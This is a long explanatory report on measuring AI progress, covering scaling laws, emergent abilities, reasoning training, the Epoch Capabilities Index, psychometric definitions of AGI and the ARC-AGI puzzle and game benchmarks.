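L is the average prediction error per token, the same logarithmic error that developers reduce in training. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

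The team's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

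The table shows what happens when a developer makes both the model and its training data ten times larger, and then does so again.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Error from limited size | Error from limited training | Total error (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

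The number of calculations in training is roughly 6 × N × D, so each row requires a hundred times as many as the one above it. The first step lowers the error by 0.199 and the second by only 0.088. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 11.4% to 13.9% and then to 15.2%, and it could never exceed 16.2%. The improvement is smooth at every size, but equal gains require more and more computation.

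A developer can also use the formula to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives errors of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

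Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. But a company that sells a model also pays for every answer the model produces, and small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

The advice on dividing a budget held up well when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways. Predictions far beyond the measured range are less reliable. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, whose error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the older formula's in one comparison and almost the same in another.

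### From prediction error to ability

L is the average error over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. A worked solution might have 1,000 tokens, of which ten are the crucial steps. If a model's probability for each of those ten rises from 0.1 to 0.9, it goes from nearly always failing to having a decent chance of success. But L falls by only 0.022, which is easy to miss on a chart.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same prediction error got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as the error fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores were no better than chance until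 the error fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. So lower error goes with greater ability, but the scaling law alone doesn't predict when a particular ability will appear. The 2.2 figure applies only to that mixture of text and that way of splitting it into tokens.

A model that predicts human writing better may also repeat human mistakes more often. Wei and colleagues cite a test on which larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat common misconceptions. The formula also has no term for human-level performance. A developer can use it to estimate the next model's prediction error, but needs a separate test to compare the model with people.

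### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases. In three-digit addition and subtraction, the small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Four- and five-digit sums required the version with 175 billion. If abilities arrive this way, the next model could acquire one that nobody expects, possibly a dangerous one.

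Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the chance that it gets a whole answer of L tokens right is about p^L. The arithmetic is the same as for a task of ten steps, and the table shows this probability alongside the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer.

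| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. If the test has 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.1% will, about nine times out of ten, get every question wrong, and a chart will show it as unable to do the task.

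The calculation treats the tokens as independent, which isn't quite true, so Schaeffer and colleagues also tested real models. They gave the GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a gradual improvement. When they added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also looked at the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first.

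Wei's team had already suggested that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If the probability of the right option rises from 30% to 32% while a wrong option falls from 31% to 29%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

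Some sharp changes remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues rescored two of their exam sets by the probability given to the right option, which can rise gradually, but it still stayed flat until the error had fallen to the threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, though in their view that does not always mean a model has become better at the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, adds that when researchers train the same model from different random starting points, the results can split into runs that gain the ability and runs that don't. Averaging the two groups can make the change look gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported cases but not all.

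For a customer, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. An invoice total with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that nearly runs is useless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar point and warns that researchers may find the smooth measure only after a jump, when they know where to look. Most of the reported jumps probably involve no sudden change inside the network, but they can still be sudden for the people who use it. Schaeffer's team has shown that much of the progress was gradual, but not that anyone could have forecast it.

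### Training on problems with checkable answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first reasoning model. Besides size and data, o1's progress came from training on problems with checkable answers, a form of reinforcement learning. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, and first trained a version called R1-Zero without using human-written solutions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that a program checked whether the model's final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, or ran the model's code to see if it worked.

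Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these gaps. The reward doesn't identify which steps in an attempt were good. If all eight attempts fail, every gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

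The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can make it succeed often, but it can make many attempts. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that language models often produce at least one correct answer to a complex task if they can try many times. At least part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from making rare successes reliable.

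R1-Zero reasoned well, but the steps it wrote out were hard to read and mixed languages. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples and then ran the reinforcement learning. It next trained the model on a selection of the model's own best answers, along with other material, and ended with a second round of reinforcement learning. That last round also covered ordinary requests, for which no program can check the answer, so another neural network scored the answers by predicting how much people would like them. Such a score is a much weaker signal than checking whether a sum is correct, which is one reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and programming than in tasks such as giving advice.

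### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%. The research institute Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's ECI to its expected score. A hypothetical benchmark might have expected scores of 12% at an ECI of 130, 50% at 140 and 88% at 150. It would separate models in that range well, but harder benchmarks would be needed to distinguish a model at 170 from one at 180. Because some models have taken both easy and hard benchmarks, Epoch can put old and new models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

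The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 |
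| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 167 |

All values but the last come from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Epoch published the last value, for GPT-6 Astra, later that month. Values change a little when Epoch adds results, and GPT-4 was at 125.8 in an earlier edition. Most scores also have a margin of error of a few points.

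Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In the September data, the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning training. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is within two points of what this trend predicts for its release date. Extended to the end of 2026, the trend reaches about 170, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. A separate measure, the length of task that a model can finish alone, also began rising faster in 2024.

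DeepSeek's two models give the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base less than a month later, scored 139.7. At the older rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken over a year. But reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the only cause, since scores began rising faster five months before OpenAI released the first o1 models. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. Their best score rose by about 4 points in the 15 months before June 2024 and by about 8 points in the next eight months, though the margins of error make both rates rough.

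Compared with the 2012 jump in image recognition, the progress of larger language models looks more like a steady climb that became steeper. It came closest to a leap in the second half of 2024, when the best score rose by almost 13 points.

Like the Artificial Analysis index, the ECI compares models only with each other, not with people. Its straight line also depends on the choice of benchmarks and on the assumption that S-shaped curves fit them. Ten-point gains at 130 and at 160 may not matter equally to a user.

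### Whether more scale will be enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made the best-known case against relying on scale in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words rather than how well it understands them. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which handle facts and rules explicitly.

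Part of this is hard to dispute. The formula measures only prediction, and the gains it predicts shrink with each hundredfold increase in compute. Larger models may also need more data than exists. The model in the last row of the scaling table needs 14 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for its small Llama 3 model, and the next step up would need 140 trillion. Wei and colleagues, who were far more optimistic about size, also accepted that some abilities may never appear, or may appear but level off below the standard people want.

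Predictions about particular failures have been less accurate. When GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and broadly the same design, later scored above chance on the same test.

Results from early 2025 partly supported each side. OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released that February, as its largest model so far. It had no reasoning training and scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which was already two months old. Increasing size alone was no longer the best way to improve a model, but reasoning training, which worked better, used the same kind of network. The program that checked answers during training was the part closest to Marcus's symbolic methods, and he could fairly count it as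 support for his view.

Many researchers shared his doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of AI researchers (AAAI, 2025). Asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*). The survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that about 67% of them were academics and 19% worked for companies. The Decoder also reports that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic.

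The question behind the 76% figure covered all current approaches, not only larger language models. It was about whether those approaches would be enough, not whether they would keep improving, so a respondent could expect rapid progress and still answer "very unlikely". It is unclear whether respondents counted reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which had been in products for only a few months, as a current approach or a new one.

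Since the survey, the best ECI score has risen from about 145 to 167, a bigger gain than the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because they expected progress to stall within a year was wrong. The AAAI panel gave more specific reasons, naming long-term planning, continual learning and understanding of the physical world as weaknesses. A higher average on written tests is poor evidence about the last two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better with practice. It reported that models struggle to learn from experience.

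## GPT-4 and GPT-5 measured against human mental abilities

GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4 on the ECI, but the index doesn't measure how far either model is from a person. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft tried to judge that distance by giving GPT-4 unusual problems and looking at its answers. Later groups assessed how well models do on each of the mental abilities that psychologists have found in people.

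### Microsoft's claim about GPT-4

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had used the model for six months while working to add it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023).

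Bubeck's team invented problems that GPT-4 was unlikely to have met in training. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023) describes two of them: writing a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers in which every line rhymes, and drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for creating pictures with written commands. WinBuzzer (2023) describes another, in which GPT-4 had to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that nothing fell. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and putting the laptop on top of them. Unusual combinations like these are a reasonable way to tell skill from recall, since a model that has only memorised proofs will struggle to write one that rhymes.

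"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 Microsoft Research paper, concluded that GPT-4 was "strikingly close to human-level performance" on the tasks it was tested on, and that it could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete AGI. The paper also reported failures, many of them on problems where GPT-4 had to work something out before starting its answer. When asked how many prime numbers lie between 150 and 250, it answered 13, but when asked to list them, it correctly listed all 18. It also made mistakes in short sums and could not learn from its conversations.

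Critics thought the title of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* went too far, with good reason. The researchers had used a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI's final training for release, so nobody outside could repeat the experiments. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, an interview with Bubeck, calls this early access an "extraordinary privilege". OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so even Microsoft's team could not rule out that the model had already seen the test problems. The paper mostly presents selected examples and concedes that its approach is subjective and informal. The researchers also worked for a company that was about to sell the model. Their examples are good evidence that GPT-4 could do some surprising things, but poor evidence of how often it could do them or how people would have done on the same problems.

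Sublime (2024) responded to the paper in *The AI Race*, arguing that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players at the computer game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it knew, while even a weak human player can handle a new map. AlphaStar had trained only on StarCraft, so its limits may not apply to a model trained on much of the web. But Sublime also listed what an AGI would need, including a memory of the problems it had already worked on, so that it would not repeat its mistakes. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 had such a memory.

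### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

For about a century, psychologists have given large groups of people many different tests and looked at which scores go together. People who do well on one kind of number puzzle usually do well on others, which suggests that the puzzles draw on a common ability. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top. The second layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems or processing sounds, and each covers narrower ones, such as telling two rhythms apart. One standard list has 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the CHC model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025).

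*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, turns the CHC model into a score for machines. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. The team includes Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the CHC model, and Gary Marcus, a critic of relying on scale. The paper leaves out physical abilities and senses such as touch and smell, and groups the rest into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score.

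They scored two OpenAI models that Microsoft sold through Azure: GPT-4 in its original form, which handled only text, and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Ability | Sample tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | questions on common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document; correct typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
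| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | find a way through a maze; imagine a shape turned round | 0% | 4% |
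| Auditory processing | write down speech; judge whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | copy text against the clock; react to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The current version of the paper and the project's website give GPT-5 a total of 57%. An earlier version of the paper gave 58%, which some later work still quotes.

Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from images and sound: four for visual processing, six for auditory processing and two for holding pictures in working memory or linking them with other material. Most of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning, as expected after OpenAI added reasoning training.

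GPT-5's remaining gaps are quite specific. It got no points for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a reasoning task in which people sort cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and are told only whether each choice was right. It also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One sample question is what Napoleon's main strategy was in his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought there. GPT-5 read and wrote quickly, but lost most of the speed points because it was slow with images and sound and often thought for a long time before answering.

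Hendrycks and colleagues define 100% as the score of someone who has mastered everything in the table, which they say is a higher standard than having a college degree. One sample question is to find the constant that makes an integral equal 1, which many graduates couldn't do. The researchers didn't test a group of people to set the 100% mark, and nobody knows what a typical adult would score. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it beats 57% of adults or that it can do 57% of what an adult can do.

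### How one zero changes the total

In an ordinary average, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Fourati argues that this flatters models with a jagged profile, and instead uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The numbers s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far a strong score can offset a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

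If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, its ordinary average is 50%. At p = 0.5 the result is 40%, at p = 0 it is 30%, and at p = −1 it is 18%. Lowering p moves the result closer to the weaker score.

As percentages of the 10 points available for each ability, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, in the order of the table. At p = 0.5, the square roots of these scores average 7.005, and squaring that average gives 49%. At p = 0, the zero for storing new memories makes the product zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives 15%.

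| Value of p | With the current scores | Fourati's result, from the earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 57% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 15% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all values from −1 to 1 | 23% | 24% |

Fourati takes the last row as the overall score, and GPT-4 gets 7% by the same method.

Almost all of the drop from 57% to 23% comes from the single zero, in memory storage. The other nine abilities have an ordinary average of 63%, a geometric mean of 58% and a harmonic mean of 53%, so they are uneven, but not enough for the choice of average to matter much. The floor has a large effect. At p = 0, raising it from a millionth to 1% would raise the result from 15% to 39%. Fourati also tries raising only the memory storage score, from 0% to 30%. With the current scores, this lifts the ordinary average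 from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

Fourati argues for the stricter method on the grounds that mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, and learning requires long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

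But some weaknesses matter much more than others. A blind adult would score zero for visual processing, and Fourati's strictest averages would put that person close to zero overall, even though blind people have general intelligence. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which are about 10% and 18% depending on the version. That is weak support, because the percentages measure different things. The 24% is a useful warning about memory, but it is no better than 57% as an estimate of how far GPT-5 is from a person.

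### Objections to the weights and the tests

The weights affect the total almost as much as the type of average. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared 80% equally, it would score 51%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This is a good answer, but a total of "57%" fits in a headline more easily than ten scores.

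*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives them credit for starting from a list the AI industry did not write, since no company can redraw the CHC model to suit its product. But it objects that they still had to choose the weights and decide how to combine scores and adapt tests for machines. The psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom published a paper in 2019 on problems with the CHC model itself.

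A deeper objection is that a few sample tasks are weaker evidence about a machine's wider abilities than about a person's. A short test works for people because their abilities go together. Someone who can follow a long argument and solve equations can very likely also remember this morning's meeting. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult.

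Human tests and their answers are often in books and on websites, so a model may have seen them in training. Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to reword questions or use similar new ones. They define each ability by a description of the task rather than a fixed set of questions, so passing their examples is not enough to pass the task, and graders can switch to better tests when they appear. This makes it harder for developers to raise a model's score by training for a particular test. But the score then depends on the grader's judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different totals. They also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to a particular culture.

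Tools also complicate the comparison, because a product may search the web to avoid inventing facts or load old conversations into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use strength in one area to cover for weakness in another. In their view, a long context window is an inefficient substitute for memory and won't work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. If graders test the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues prefer, an assistant that saves notes could pass some of the memory tasks, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day. A test of whether neural networks can learn as people do should examine the model without its notes.

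### Google DeepMind's ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. They thought earlier attempts, including *A Definition of AGI*, missed parts of human thinking and lacked a solid comparison with people.

Their list has eight basic abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing speech, text or actions. Metacognition is knowing how one's own thinking works and checking it, for example by noticing that one doesn't know an answer. Executive functions include planning, resisting an impulse and switching to another approach. Two further abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Each ability is divided into narrower ones. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to buy milk when you next go to the shop and forgetting outdated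 information.

The two lists overlap a lot but divide the mind differently, which could greatly affect the results. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Burnell and colleagues don't treat any of those three as a separate ability. They put knowledge under memory, reading under perception and writing under generation. They also list learning, attention and social cognition as separate abilities, so a model that is mainly good at schoolwork would have fewer strong scores.

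In their protocol, researchers first run the system on a broad set of private tasks for each ability, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the share of people the system beats on each ability. If it does better than 640 out of 1,000 people on the memory tasks, it is at the 64th percentile for memory.

Burnell and colleagues chose adults with an upper secondary education for the sample because practical tasks draw on knowledge that people usually gain through schooling and adult life. These adults' performance is a lower standard than the complete mastery required for 100% in *A Definition of AGI*, and a more informative one because it is measured. Testing people is also slower and more expensive, and every result needs a margin of error because even a small change in the instructions can alter a score.

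Text illustrates how hard it is to give people and machines the same test. People have to make out letters on a page, while a language model receives text directly as tokens. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on paper. Receiving tokens can also be a disadvantage. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-4 no points for recognising letters within words, partly because the model handles pieces of words rather than single letters.

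Burnell and colleagues do not include speed, creativity or willingness to take risks among their ten abilities, but they want researchers to study these too. They also warn that a good profile does not replace testing a system on the work it will do. Nobody has yet shown how much a low score for, say, attention would affect a product in use.

### The Kaggle contest and the missing scores for 2026

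The framework is hard to apply because good tests don't exist for about half of the abilities it lists. Burnell and colleagues showed only invented profiles and did not score any real model. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Entrants designed tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, and could try them on a range of leading models. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, the prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

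*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by a contestant who entered a test of executive functions, attributes the contest to the difficulty of telling whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one. Google had promised the results for 1 June, but its announcement still listed no winners in late November. Even good winning tests would complete only part of the first stage, and someone would still have to give them to a representative sample of people.

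Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model on either framework. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the original paper's scores. The best ECI score has risen by 17 points since GPT-5, about 70% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models now on sale would probably score above 57%, at least in reasoning. The ECI doesn't show whether the zero for storing new memories has changed.

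## Learning unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI tests

The ability profiles describe what a model can already do. François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), is more interested in how much practice a model needs before it can do something new. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and ARC Prize runs three tests based on this idea. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

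If two chess players are equally strong, but one has played a thousand games and the other ten million, the first has learned far more from each game, though a tournament would rank them as equals. Chollet discounts skill that comes from huge amounts of training because a developer can nearly always get more of it by adding data, and that skill may be useless on the next problem. A translation program's customers may not care how it became good until they have a job that nobody has collected examples for.

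People bring prior knowledge to a new game, so the tests allow for some shared knowledge. A solver needs to know that objects persist and can collide, what symmetry and "inside" mean, roughly how gravity works, and that some things act with a purpose. The puzzles don't involve language or school subjects.

### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule, different for each puzzle, turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A puzzle in this style might pair a grid of several coloured shapes on a black background with one that has only the largest shape, moved to the bottom edge. After three such pairs, most people would see that the rule is to keep the largest shape and let it fall.

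ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine more steps. In a harder version of the example, the largest shape might first take the colour of its nearest neighbour and then fall, leaving a trail in its new colour. The solver has to work out the new colour before drawing the trail, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives this dependence between steps as one reason ARC-AGI-2 is harder. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

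ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models without reasoning training still did poorly in 2026. Reasoning models did much better. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which customers could not yet buy, scored 75% at a cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $1,000 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

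On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in spring 2025, while people averaged 60% (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). People kept that lead for about a year. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

Some of this progress may be the kind of skill Chollet wanted to discount. The official puzzles are private, so a model can't memorise them, but a developer can use a model to generate millions of similar ones, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence comes from a test that gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither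 the test nor any colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a square move left, and later discover that the square can pass a red line only after touching a blue one. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

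Twenty-five of the games are public, as a demonstration. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them to test commercial models. The private games are harder for both people and machines, so scores on the public games cannot be compared with official scores.

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game. ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level, and sent the others back to their designers.

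The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with these people. For each level, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and takes the person in the middle as the human baseline (the slower of the middle two if the number is even). If that person needed h actions and the model needed a, then:

level score = (h/a)²

Because of the square, a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Only moves in the game count, and the model can think for as long as it likes before each one. Later levels carry more weight, as in this invented game with five levels:

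| Level | Baseline actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **15** | **4.03** |

The score for the game is 4.03/15, or 27%, even though the model finished four of the five levels. A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which makes up for a few wasted actions on other levels, but no game can score more than 100%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so completing a level is always worth at least 4%. The official result is the average over all games.

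### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

At release the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.40%. In the first published scores, Gemini led with 0.37%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at that point was the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize's revised April paper uses the median instead, which is easier to meet but made almost no difference to the scores of models that could hardly finish a level.

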